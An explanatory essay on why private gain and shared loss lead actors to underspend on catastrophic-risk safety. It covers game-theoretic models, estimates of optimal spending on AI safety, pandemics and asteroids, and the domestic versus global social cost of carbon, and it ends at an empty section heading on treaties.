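# Private gain and shared loss in global catastrophic risk: why actors spend too little on safety, and how far climate change is a guide

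## The argument that private gain and shared loss lead to too little safety

A global catastrophic risk is a chance of serious harm to people worldwide. The usual examples are nuclear war, a severe pandemic, extreme climate change and a large asteroid impact. Many researchers now add misaligned AI, which is an AI system that pursues aims its makers did not intend. An existential risk is a chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

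Asteroids come whatever anybody does. Most of the other dangers arise from things that people do for a reason. A power company burns coal because coal is cheap, and a virologist alters a virus to learn how it spreads. Whoever does the dangerous thing tends to keep a good part of the benefit, while the harm, if it comes, falls on everyone. Economists and philosophers have argued from this that people, companies and countries run more risk, and pay for less safety, than would be best for all of them together. The argument has four premises:

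1. The actor keeps much of the gain from the dangerous action.
2. The possible loss falls on everyone, so the actor bears only a small share of it.
3. The actor decides by its own gain and its own loss.
4. Nobody can charge the actor for the loss that falls on others, or bind all the actors at once to a safer course.

If all four hold, the actor takes more risk than is best for all.

Suppose an action brings a total benefit G and, given what everyone else will do, raises the chance of a catastrophe by p. The catastrophe would do total harm L. The world as a whole gains from the action if G is greater than pL. The actor keeps a share g of the benefit and bears a share s of the loss, so it goes ahead if gG is greater than spL, or equivalently, if G is greater than (s/g)pL. When s is smaller than g, the actor takes every action whose benefit lies between (s/g)pL and pL, even though the world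 as a whole loses from it.

Whether an actor takes a risky action depends on the ratio of its share of the benefit to its share of the harm. A company that kept a thousandth of the benefit and bore a thousandth of the harm would make the choice that is best for the world, and an inventor whose work mostly enriches other people may even be too cautious. With precautions, however, the actor normally pays the whole cost. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a total loss L, of which the actor bears a share s. A precaution that costs c and lowers the chance of catastrophe by d is worth having whenever c is less than dL, but the actor buys it only when c is less than sdL. An actor may therefore spend too little on safety even when it has no particular incentive to take too many dangerous actions. This does not mean that the best amount of risk is zero, since some actions are worth the danger for everybody.

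### An emitter of carbon and a laboratory

A company that runs a coal-fired power station keeps the profit from the electricity it sells. Its carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, and the warming harms farmers and coastal towns in countries where the company has never sold anything. The directors answer to shareholders, and unless some government taxes or limits emissions, the company pays nothing for the damage. Cleaner equipment would cost it money now and spare its own shareholders almost none of the harm. The same holds for a single person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the example of someone who could pollute less, but would make too small a difference for anyone, including that person, to notice.

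A laboratory, unlike a power station, might do all the damage by itself. In 2000 the Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States started up a new particle collider. Some people feared that its collisions could create a "strangelet", a speck of an unfamiliar kind of matter that would convert everything it touched until the Earth became a dense sphere about 100 metres across. Most experts thought this extremely unlikely. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) recounts how groups at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, tried to put an upper limit on the chance, based on the Moon's survival under bombardment by cosmic rays. CERN's limit was 1 in 500 million a year. Brookhaven's was 1 in 500,000, with alternatives of 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500 billion under different assumptions.

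In *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster each year and put the loss at $600 trillion, which gives an expected loss of about $500 million over the machine's ten years of operation. He put the benefit, net of costs, at $400 million, so the world as a whole would be $100 million worse off in expectation. If the United States kept all the benefit, however, it would be $375 million better off, because Americans were about a twentieth of the world's people and their share of the expected loss would be about $25 million.

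Parson warns that figures this uncertain can support either conclusion. With CERN's limit, the expected loss to the whole world falls to $10 million, while a conventional value for each human life would multiply the harm by 40 to 100. The collider also fits premise 1 only loosely, since nobody stood to get rich from it. On a sceptical view, its benefits were national pride and the satisfaction of a few physicists' curiosity, but these still go to the countries and physicists involved.

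*Addressing Catastrophic Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2012) distinguishes commons problems such as climate change, which many actors bring on themselves together, from dangers such as a deepwater oil spill, which harms mainly people who had no part in the drilling. The argument about private gain and shared loss applies to both, because an emitter who is also a victim still bears only a small share of the loss. The physicists at Brookhaven would have died with everyone else if their collider had caused a global catastrophe, but whether that prospect is reason enough for care is a separate question.

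### Companies, countries and generations

Within one country, premise 4 is often false. A chemical company keeps its profits while its neighbours breathe the fumes, but a government with authority over both can fine the company, inspect it or close it down. Governments vary greatly in how well they use these powers.

The argument also applies to countries. A government that gains growth or military strength from a new technology keeps most of the benefit, but most of the people an accident would harm live abroad and have no vote in its decisions. No world government exists to charge the country for that harm. A state might therefore regulate its companies exactly as its own citizens would want and still allow more risk than the world should accept.

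Even a world government that faithfully served every living person would leave out people not yet born. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and minister Andrew Leigh, describes them as stakeholders without representation: they cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance, sue for damages or pay the present generation to protect them. How much their exclusion adds to the argument depends on a moral question. On what philosophers call a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, so people who never come to exist lose nothing by extinction. Someone who holds that view can drop the third level for extinction, but it is harder to drop for climate damage, which future people will have to live with.

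### External costs and public goods

An external cost is a cost that an action imposes on people other than the one who acts. Smoke from a chemical works is an example, and so is an added chance of a worldwide disaster. A global public good is a benefit that reaches everyone in the world and that nobody can be excluded from. If one country makes its virus laboratories safer, people everywhere become a little safer too, whether or not their governments contributed. That gives each government a reason to hope that others will pay. Economists call enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it free riding.

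Writers on catastrophe often borrow an example from *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968). A herdsman who adds one animal to a common pasture gets all the money from its sale, which Hardin scores as nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so his part of it is only a fraction of −1. He and the others therefore keep adding animals until the pasture fails.

The herdsman's reasoning matches premises 1 and 2, but the thing at stake is different. Grass that one cow eats is gone for the others, whereas one person's protection from extinction leaves no less for anyone else. The problem is that too few people pay to produce that protection, as with a lighthouse that serves every passing ship. The standard remedy for a pasture, letting an owner fence the land and charge for grazing, doesn't work here because no one can exclude people from humanity's survival. The analogy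 fits better if the pasture stands for the total risk that the world is willing to tolerate, since each risky project then leaves less room for the next, but this requires somebody to have set that total first.

### Two games

An actor's choice may also depend on what it expects others to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such problems as having the structure of a many-person prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both prefer the outcome where both cooperate to the one where neither does. An example with two countries, A and B, shows this. If a country takes care, it loses 3, and each country, including itself, gains 2. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's.

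| | B takes care | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A does not** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B takes care, A gets 1 by doing the same and 2 by free riding. If B does not, A gets −1 by taking care and 0 by doing nothing. A therefore does better by doing nothing in either case. The same is true for B, so both do nothing and get 0, when each would have got 1 if both had taken care.

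In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each player prefers to cooperate if sure that the other will, and otherwise prefers not to. Changing one assumption turns the example above into an assurance game. Suppose care works only when both countries take it, because a single careless laboratory would undo the effort of all the others. Taking care still lowers a country's payoff by 3. Joint care then adds 4 to each country's payoff before that 3 is subtracted, and care by one country alone adds nothing.

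| | B takes care | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| **A does not** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

Now A does best by matching B. Taking care gains A 1 if B is careful and loses it 3 if B is not, so with these figures A takes care if it thinks the chance that B will too is above three in four. Inspections or a credible promise could be enough to get both countries to the better result. They would not be enough in the prisoner's dilemma, at least if the countries play it only once, because A would free ride even if it were certain that B would be careful. Somebody would have to change the payoffs or make the agreement binding, which premise 4 rules out. Much of the disagreement about dangerous technologies is about which of the two tables is more accurate.

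### Where the argument comes from

The argument is much older than most of the dangers people now apply it to. In *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, Taylor credits Hobbes and Hume with the first full statements of it, and notes that Hume, unlike Hobbes, saw that group size matters.

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, based the modern version of the argument on group size. He argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act to further a shared interest, even when they agree completely about what would be good for them, unless somebody forces them or rewards each of them separately for helping. Social scientists had commonly assumed that they would. Small groups may take some voluntary action, but usually less than would be best. Olson studied labour unions, farm lobbies and cartels. Ostrom, in *Collective Action and the Evolution of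 Social Norms*, calls the claim about large groups provocative and says it soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Olson allowed that altruists might behave otherwise, but thought this exception usually had no practical importance. Premise 3 carries the same qualification.

After the Kobe earthquake of January 1995, the economist Richard Zeckhauser wrote *Economics of Catastrophes*, which treated the AIDS epidemic as a case in which many people's actions produce an outcome that is bad for all of them. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described reducing existential risk as a global public good that markets may undersupply. He added in 2013 that even a world state would capture only a small fraction of the value, because most of the people who stand to benefit live in the future.

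Posner's *Catastrophe* fits only partly into this history. It has a chapter on why so little is being done about catastrophic risks, but in Parson's summary its explanation rests partly on psychological, cultural and social factors that make it hard to think clearly about them. This differs from the argument about private gain and shared loss because people who misjudge a danger need better information, whereas those who judge it correctly but bear little of the loss need a different incentive.

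Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) brought both parts of Bostrom's point to a wider public. According to the Australian Treasury lecture, Ord held that reducing existential risk involves the difficulties of both coordination between countries and policy across generations. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century at about one in six, of which misaligned AI accounted for ten percentage points and engineered pandemics for three.

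In a May 2026 lecture in Tasmania, Leigh put the argument in economic terms. The marginal social benefit of reducing the risk (what a little more effort is worth to everybody) exceeds the marginal private benefit (what that effort is worth to whoever makes it). Leigh names five forces that widen this gap, including the absence of future generations from present decisions and the free riding of countries on one another's efforts. A third concerns innovation. In his model, the chance of extinction rises with the stock of dangerous capability and falls with the stock of defensive capacity. Companies and states gain profit or strategic advantage from capability, whereas much of the benefit of defence goes to rivals and later generations. Leigh concludes that the mix of innovation is wrong, without claiming that there is too much innovation overall.

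Leigh's remaining two forces, uncertainty and the politics of prevention, would affect even a government that bore the whole loss. Insurers can price house fires, which strike about one house in 300 each year, because they have long records. No such record exists for extinction, and Leigh fears that official estimates may be too low, though sparse evidence can also make them too high. On the politics of prevention, the political scientist Daniel Drezner observes that leaders are rewarded for responding to a crisis but can hardly claim credit for preventing one, because voters seldom ask what would have happened otherwise.

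## How much safety each actor would pay for

The test for a single precaution is whether the actor's own share of the loss makes it worth the cost, and the same test applies to each further dollar of safety spending. A government that considers only its own country's interest spends on safety until the last dollar lowers the country's expected loss by a dollar. The world as a whole should spend more, until the last dollar lowers everyone's combined expected loss by a dollar, because that combined loss is larger than any one country's. How much more depends on how fast the returns to safety spending fall.

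### An invented example

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion and that its chance is 1% if nobody spends anything on safety. Spending lowers the chance p along a curve:

p = 1% × e^(−M/10)

Here M is the total that all countries spend, in billions of dollars. Each further $10 billion removes about 63% of the remaining risk. With no spending, the expected loss is 1% of $100 trillion, or $1,000 billion. At a total of M, another $1 billion lowers the expected loss by about $100e^(−M/10) billion. This reduction equals the $1 billion spent when M = 10 ln 100, so the best total for the world is about $46 billion, which leaves a risk of 0.01%.

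A country that bears a share s of the loss counts only that share of the benefit, so it stops spending when total spending reaches 10 ln(100s) billion dollars. For a country that bears 25% of the loss, this is about $32 billion. Ten equal countries together spend about $23 billion. With a hundred equal countries, the first dollar lowers each country's own expected loss by only a dollar, so none has a reason to start.

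The last two columns of the table show what happens if safety is ten times cheaper, so that $1 billion achieves what $10 billion did before.

| Who decides | Share of the loss each bears | Total spending | Remaining risk | Total spending, cheap safety | Remaining risk, cheap safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole world together | 100% | $46bn | 0.01% | $6.9bn | 0.001% |
| One large country alone | 25% | $32bn | 0.04% | $5.5bn | 0.004% |
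| Ten equal countries | 10% | $23bn | 0.1% | $4.6bn | 0.01% |
| A hundred equal countries | 1% | nothing | 1% | $2.3bn | 0.1% |

The large country spends about 70% of the best amount but leaves four times as much risk, so comparing budgets alone understates the problem.

If there are also several smaller countries that each bear 10% of the loss, they pay nothing. Once the large country has paid its $32 billion, another dollar would lower a smaller country's expected loss by only 40 cents. The smaller countries would contribute if the total were below $23 billion, but the large country pays more than that out of self-interest. Only the country with the most to lose pays, and whether its payment makes everyone safe enough depends on the danger.

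All this assumes that each government takes the others' spending as given and that none can make a binding promise. If ten equal countries could make a binding agreement, each would pay $4.6 billion and face an expected loss of $1 billion. Without one, each would pay $2.3 billion on average and face an expected loss of $10 billion.

Cheaper safety narrows the gap between what the large country spends and what the world should spend, because the first few dollars then buy most of the protection, and even a country with a small share of the loss finds those worth spending. The gap falls from about $14 billion to $1.4 billion, and a hundred equal countries go from doing nothing to removing nine tenths of the risk. If safety were instead ten times more expensive than in the original example, the world should spend about $230 billion, but the large country would spend $92 billion and ten equal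 countries would spend nothing. Research that makes safety cheaper can therefore help even when governments fail to cooperate.

### Too little compared with what?

The claim that governments spend too little on safety needs a standard of comparison. In the example, the large country's own interest justifies spending $32 billion, and counting the benefit to foreigners raises that to $46 billion. If the country spent only $5 billion, its indifference to foreigners would explain why it didn't go from $32 billion to $46 billion, but not why it spent less than $32 billion. Climate economists make a similar distinction when they calculate a domestic cost of carbon, which counts only the damage that emissions do to the emitting country.

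In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimated what a purely selfish society would pay. He starts from Covid-19, when the United States reduced economic activity by nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. American agencies also value a statistical life at around $10 million, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

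Jones models society as one person who divides income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which there is a single chance of extinction. Spending lowers that chance along a curve like the one in the invented example, except that no amount of money can remove part of the risk. The best share of income to spend on safety, s, satisfies this equation:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × remaining risk × value of life

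Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years of consumption for an average American. Jones uses deliberately low figures for the other two terms and gets 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

His full baseline is less cautious. In it, the initial risk is 1%, half of that is removable, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The optimal spending falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is halved, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable.

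Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the initial risk from between 0 and 2% and varying the other main quantities. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Jones gave no weight to future people in any of these results.

The runs with no spending combine a low risk with ineffective ways of reducing it. Jones's rough test multiplies the amount society would pay to remove all the removable risk, in years of GDP, by a measure of how effective a decade of spending is. Some spending is worthwhile if the result is above 1. In the baseline, the two numbers are 0.6 and 5, so the result is 3. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the result would be 0.3, and a selfish society should spend nothing.

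The average of 8.1% shows that high figures do not depend on one favorable choice of inputs, but it is not the best budget under uncertainty. Each simulation finds the best amount for a society that knows its risk and how much spending would reduce it, whereas a real government must choose one budget without knowing either.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, notes that Jones does not specify who would do the spending. If the GDP in the model belongs to one country, that country's own interest justifies spending 15.8% of it. If it belongs to the whole world, each country's spending achieves less. Jones's equation then gives about 1.5% of GDP for a country that has a quarter of the world's output and pays alone, and nothing for a country with a fifth. For the United States, which has roughly a quarter, 1.5% would still be more than $450 billion a year. But this result is close to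 the point where spending stops being worthwhile, so Jones's baseline is much weaker evidence about national self-interest if the GDP is the world's.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley count only American lives. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use published estimates to put the chance of such a catastrophe over the next decade at about 1.85%, which gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in one.

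Shulman and Thornley then list measures that the United States could take, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens, steps to make accidental nuclear war less likely, and research on AI safety. They expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion. They assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Even with a discount rate of 7% a year, the benefit is worth $646 billion today, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans who are already alive.

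The weakest step is the reduction of 0.1 points, which Shulman and Thornley support with a thought experiment rather than data. They ask the reader to imagine many worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. On these assumptions, the benefits would be less than the $400 billion cost if the true reduction were below about 0.06 points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is more likely. With that figure, a central estimate of the value of life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

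The case for the pandemic measures is firmer because it does not depend on a catastrophe on this scale. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost.

The two studies differ greatly on how much to spend on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade, or $1 billion a year. Jones treats one per cent of American GDP, more than $310 billion a year, as a minimum. Shulman and Thornley price a list of projects, while Jones assumes that more money keeps buying more safety along a smooth curve. If useful projects run out after the first few billion dollars, his percentages are far too high, however large the danger is.

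### What governments spend

Figures for actual spending are incomplete. Shulman and Thornley report that the United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019 and that funding to prevent future pandemics has not grown much since. They put spending to reduce catastrophic risk from AI at under $100 million a year. A more recent online essay, *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety*, puts US spending on AI safety at $1–2 billion a year but cites no source. Part of the difference may come from whether safety includes work that also makes a product easier to sell, such as making a chatbot follow instructions.

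In January 2026 Jones told Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that the right amount to spend was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner also conclude, in the April 2026 revision of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), that current efforts on AI safety are insufficient. But they use a similar kind of model, so their agreement with Jones is not independent evidence.

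Even $2 billion a year would be less than a hundredth of Jones's minimum, but twice what Shulman and Thornley budget for AI. Whether the United States spends too little on AI safety by its own standards therefore depends heavily on which study is more accurate. The shortfall is clearer for pandemics. Shulman and Thornley's measures against them would cost about $30 billion a year, some ten times what the country spent on biosecurity in 2019.

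Asteroids are the best check on all this, because nobody profits from an asteroid and astronomers can estimate the odds. The United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defence from 2015 to 2024, and about $300 million in 2025. Chevalier calculated the value of life that would justify this spending. She put the yearly chance that an asteroid would destroy the United States or a large part of it at 2.4 in a million, and guessed that American efforts had halved it. Over ten years, that reduction would save an expected 4,000 or so American lives, at a total cost she generously put at $3 billion. The implied value of an American life is about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would suggest.

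This calculation assumes that every dollar buys the same amount of safety. If returns diminish, an actor may already be spending the right amount even when the average cost per life saved is low. The large country in the invented example spends $32 billion to lower its own expected loss by $240 billion, a return of more than seven to one, but it is still right to stop there because further spending would lower that loss by less than it cost. Chevalier allows for this and other corrections and still thinks that spending is probably low. Similarly, Shulman and Thornley's list might pass the test as a whole even if some of its more expensive items fail.

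### When a country neglects its own interest

If these estimates are even roughly right, a government that cared only about its own citizens would still spend far more on pandemics than the United States does, and probably more on asteroids. Free riding among countries therefore cannot be the whole explanation. NASA and the European Space Agency account for most of the world's spending on planetary defence, and NASA spends the larger share, so the United States is not relying on others to deal with asteroids. On climate change, by contrast, Shulman and Thornley give the move from fossil fuels to renewable energy as an example of a measure that is too expensive for any nation to fund alone in its own interest, but worthwhile for a coalition.

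Free riding may still matter inside each country. Shulman and Thornley note that many people have an interest in a safer world but few have an interest in working for one. The Australian Treasury lecture applies this to voters, who gain almost nothing by studying existential risk because one vote has so little influence on it. A government can therefore fail to act in its citizens' interest even when all of them would welcome protection.

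Short political terms make this worse, since the politician who pays for prevention has often left office before it does any good. But short terms alone explain little, because governments do build dams and fund research that will pay off long after the next election. Politicians also get credit for a dam, which they seldom do for prevention. Governments can promise prevention without funding it, as happened with asteroid defence. In 2005 Congress required NASA to find at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or more across by 2020, but then gave the project little money. Serious work on deflecting asteroids began only in 2015.

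Many people also find it hard to take rare events seriously. Covid-19 seems to support this, because a country that had spent little on preparation gave up 4% of its GDP once people were dying. But Chevalier points out that people could keep some of the protection from Covid-19 to themselves, which they can't do with protection from extinction. People who stayed at home protected themselves more than they protected others, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first.

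Americans must still have remembered the danger of pandemics in 2022, but that year's PREVENT Pandemics Act contained only about $2 billion of new money for preventing them. Congress dropped a further $2.7 billion for prevention when it turned President Biden's Build Back Better bill into the Inflation Reduction Act. The public also cares about asteroids. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's highest priority, and only 9% thought NASA should not do it at all. These cases suggest that ignorance of rare dangers matters less than the weak rewards for acting on them, although survey respondents did not have to pay for what they supported.

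Doubt about the risk better explains low spending on AI safety. By Jones's test, a government that put the danger at 0.1% could reasonably spend nothing. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that answers to an earlier survey of this kind varied implausibly with small changes in wording, so a sceptical official has grounds for discounting such numbers.

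But being unsure about the risk is different from being confident that it is low. Someone who thinks risks of 0.1% and 2% are equally likely has an average estimate of about 1%, which is Jones's baseline. Doubt about the odds also explains little for asteroids, since Chevalier cites a NASA estimate of about 1 in 700,000 a year for a strike that might end civilisation.

Chevalier also raises the possibility that people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths. If so, it would be a mistake to multiply the value of one life by the number of lives, and low spending might reflect what people want. Americans' apparent enthusiasm for asteroid defence is some evidence against this, but it does not show how much they would pay.

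### People the calculations leave out

All these estimates of national self-interest leave out foreigners. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* summarises an extension of Jones's model that includes them. The essay is written for people outside effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The extension estimates how much a country cares about foreigners from the part of its foreign aid that saves lives. Because AI safety would protect foreigners too, including this modest concern raises Jones's cautious estimate from 1.8% of GDP to 4%.

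Counting people who do not yet exist could justify much more spending. Jones considers a society that also cares about as many future people as are now alive, and values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of a present adult. This triples the value of survival. In the baseline, the best level of spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Across the simulations, the average rises from 8.1% to 18.4%, and the share of runs with no spending falls from 33% to 15%.

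This adds another gap, which would remain even if every country cooperated perfectly. In the invented example, the best total spending is $46 billion when the loss is $100 trillion. If counting future people made the loss a thousand times greater, the best total would rise to about $115 billion. Because spending has diminishing returns, a thousandfold disagreement about the loss becomes only about a 2.5-fold disagreement about spending. The extra spending would still make the remaining risk a thousand times lower, which matters to someone who gives great weight to the future.

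For extinction, this gap disappears on a person-affecting view. On other views, its size depends partly on the discount rate. The Australian Treasury lecture points out that discounting lives at 5% a year would make Christopher Columbus worth more than all 8 billion people alive today. Few people would accept that, yet economists often discount the future at 3% to 5% a year, which makes people living a few centuries from now count for almost nothing.

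Shulman and Thornley think that counting future people makes less practical difference than these figures suggest. The best ways to prevent extinction are mostly also good ways to save people now alive, so a government that followed ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already pay for them. Further measures would then add less. They illustrate this with a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people and a 10% chance that such an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe, for an overall risk of 1%. Safer research could halve the chance of an outbreak, and early detection could halve the chance that an outbreak leads to catastrophe. Whichever measure is adopted first would remove half a percentage point of risk, and the other would then remove only a quarter of a point.

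The main exception is protection that does little for people now alive, such as a refuge from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley would let governments spend as much on refuges as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of the future. At $5 a year from each American, that would be about $1.65 billion a year. They oppose going much further, partly because voters would reject heavy sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. This argument is about what a democracy should do and can sustain, and it leaves open how large the interests of future people are.

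### Whether wealth brings safety

Some economists expect part of the problem to shrink as the world gets richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model a society in which better technology raises both possible consumption and danger. A planner, meaning a single decision-maker for everybody, chooses how much consumption to give up for safety. If A is the level of technology and x is the fraction of possible consumption that the planner allows, then:

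- consumption = Ax
- yearly risk = a constant × A^α × x^β, where β is greater than α and both are positive

If x stays the same, the risk rises as technology advances. But because β is greater than α, the planner can lower x fast enough to hold the risk steady and still let consumption grow.

A richer society has two reasons to choose more safety. An extra dollar of consumption matters less to people who already have plenty, and survival is worth more because life is better. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore call safety a luxury. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as society gets richer, the risk of catastrophe rises at first and then falls towards zero. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have found it in models of pollution.

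The fall matters because even a small constant risk is fatal in the long run. A world with a 0.1% risk of extinction every year would have about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and no chance of lasting for ever. If the yearly risk instead halved every century, the chance of lasting for ever would be about 87%. A society therefore does not become safe by stopping all technical progress at a dangerous level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state in the abstract of a December 2025 version of their paper that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

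They limit their result to faster progress in all technologies, so it does not cover a case in which dangerous technologies speed up and protective ones do not. They also say the result is weaker if the danger comes from trying something new. If each experiment carries its own chance of disaster, doing the same experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged unless policy responds.

Actual spending only weakly supports the claim that safety is a luxury, meaning something on which spending rises faster than income. By Chevalier's estimate, Europeans spend about half as much per head on asteroid defence as Americans do, and have about half the income. If safety were a luxury, they should spend less than half as much, though two cases prove little either way. Most other countries spend next to nothing, which fits the claim, but free riding would explain this just as well.

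Carl Shulman, Thornley's co-author, made a more basic objection to an early version of the model. He argued that it leaves out most of the problem by giving the decision to a single planner, who would have no nuclear arsenals because there would be no rivals. Real governments build dangerous weapons and technologies because they fear that a rival will conquer or overtake them, and they may keep doing so however rich they become. In his view, conflict and the failure to strike bargains matter more than the level of consumption.

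One could reply that neglecting future people is a larger problem than neglecting people in other countries. An American government that cared equally about everyone alive today might pay perhaps ten times as much for safety, while one that cared fully about future Americans might pay vastly more. Shulman answered that caring more about the future also makes winning more valuable. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists argued for a preventive war because they feared lasting totalitarian rule. Governments that care more about the distant future might therefore spend more on safety but also fight harder to control that future.

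Shulman's objection is compatible with the effect of wealth on a single country's choices, but it undermines the inference from that effect to a safer world, because two rich rivals can afford both more safety and more weapons. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth can raise the risk if policy fails badly enough, and an arms race that neither side wants could be such a failure.

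## Climate change as the standard example

Carbon dioxide fits the argument about private gain and shared loss unusually well, for countries as much as for power companies. A country that burns coal keeps the electricity, wages and tax revenue, and no other government can charge it for the damage. Each extra tonne almost certainly does a little harm, whereas a collider or a virus laboratory carries a small chance of sudden disaster. The damage from one more tonne therefore replaces pL, the expected loss to the world, in the test for a risky action.

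### What one tonne costs

Economists call that damage, added up over future years and discounted to the present, the social cost of carbon. The domestic cost of carbon is the part that falls on the emitting country. The United States has published official estimates of both, because its agencies weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations.

Under Presidents Obama and Biden, the agencies counted damage anywhere in the world. The economist Eben Lazarus (2024) gives $51 a tonne as the latest figure from the government's interagency working group, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted its own estimate of $190 in late 2023. The first Trump administration counted only damage inside the United States, and its estimates ranged from about $1 to $7, depending on the discount rate. At a 3% rate, the estimate was about $7 for domestic damage and about $50 for global damage, so roughly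 six sevenths of the harm fell on other countries.

Which figure a government should use depends partly on whom it serves. Writers for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, urged the EPA to report the American benefits of its rules alongside the global ones, because Americans pay for the rules. Supporters of the global figure often reply that other countries will cut more if the United States does. But if a tonne of emissions costs the United States $7 and the world $50, self-interest alone would justify using the global figure only if each tonne cut in America led to about six more tonnes of cuts abroad.

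*Country-level social cost of carbon* (Ricke, Drouet and colleagues, 2018) estimated the damage country by country. It combined climate projections with evidence on how temperature had affected economic growth, and found a median global cost of $417 a tonne. An earlier conference abstract, *Deep uncertainty and broad heterogeneity in country-level social cost of carbon*, gives national figures from −$11 to $86, with India's the highest. The American figure was about $48, nearly seven times the official domestic estimate but only 12% of the global total.

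Ricke's estimates put the United States among the countries with the most to lose from climate change, but they also imply that other countries, taken together, would get nearly nine tenths of the benefit from an American cut in emissions. This contradicts her comment when the study came out, reported in *US, India and Saudi Arabia could be biggest climate losers* (Kalaugher 2018), that it was "a total myth" that American cuts would mainly benefit other countries.

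The economist Richard Tol objected to the evidence behind these figures. A hot year surprises people, but they can prepare for a hotter climate, so the effect of a weather shock differs from that of climate change. His objection applies more to the size of the damage than to its division among countries. In the conference abstract, too, the national totals were very uncertain, but the ranking of countries hardly changed under different assumptions.

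### The tax that self-interest justifies

A government that wants the best result for its own citizens should cut emissions until avoiding another tonne costs as much as that tonne would harm them. Bilal and Känzig (2025), in *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, set this out in a short model. A country's well-being is the size of its economy at temperature T, minus what it spends on cutting emissions:

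W = Y(T) − C(D) × Y(0)

Here D is the fraction of the economy that no longer emits carbon, C(D) is the cost of getting that far, as a share of the economy, and Y(0) is the size of the economy without further warming. If E is total world emissions and S(E) the warming they cause, the best choice of D satisfies:

−Y′(T) × S′(E) = C′(D)

The left side is the domestic cost of carbon, which is the harm a degree of warming does to the country multiplied by the warming from one more tonne. The right side is the cost of avoiding that tonne. A world planner would replace the left side with the sum of this harm across all countries, and so would always cut emissions more.

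A carbon tax equal to the domestic cost of emissions gives companies the right incentive from the country's point of view. Suppose an American factory can avoid a tonne of emissions for $30. A selfish government using the official domestic figure of $7 would let it go on emitting. Using Ricke and colleagues' $48, the government would want the cut, but it would refuse one that cost $100, even though the world would gain a net $317. If every country set its tax this way, the national figures would add up to $417, but nobody would pay more than $86 for a tonne. A country that gains from warming would have a selfish reason to subsidise emissions.

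Even these taxes may be too high for a country acting alone. Bourany and Rosenthal-Kay (2025) point out that a carbon tax in one country reduces demand for oil and gas, which lowers the world price and leads other countries to burn more. If this extra burning offset a fifth of the emissions cut, each tonne cut in the United States would be worth about $38 to Americans instead of $48.

### Treaties that nobody can enforce

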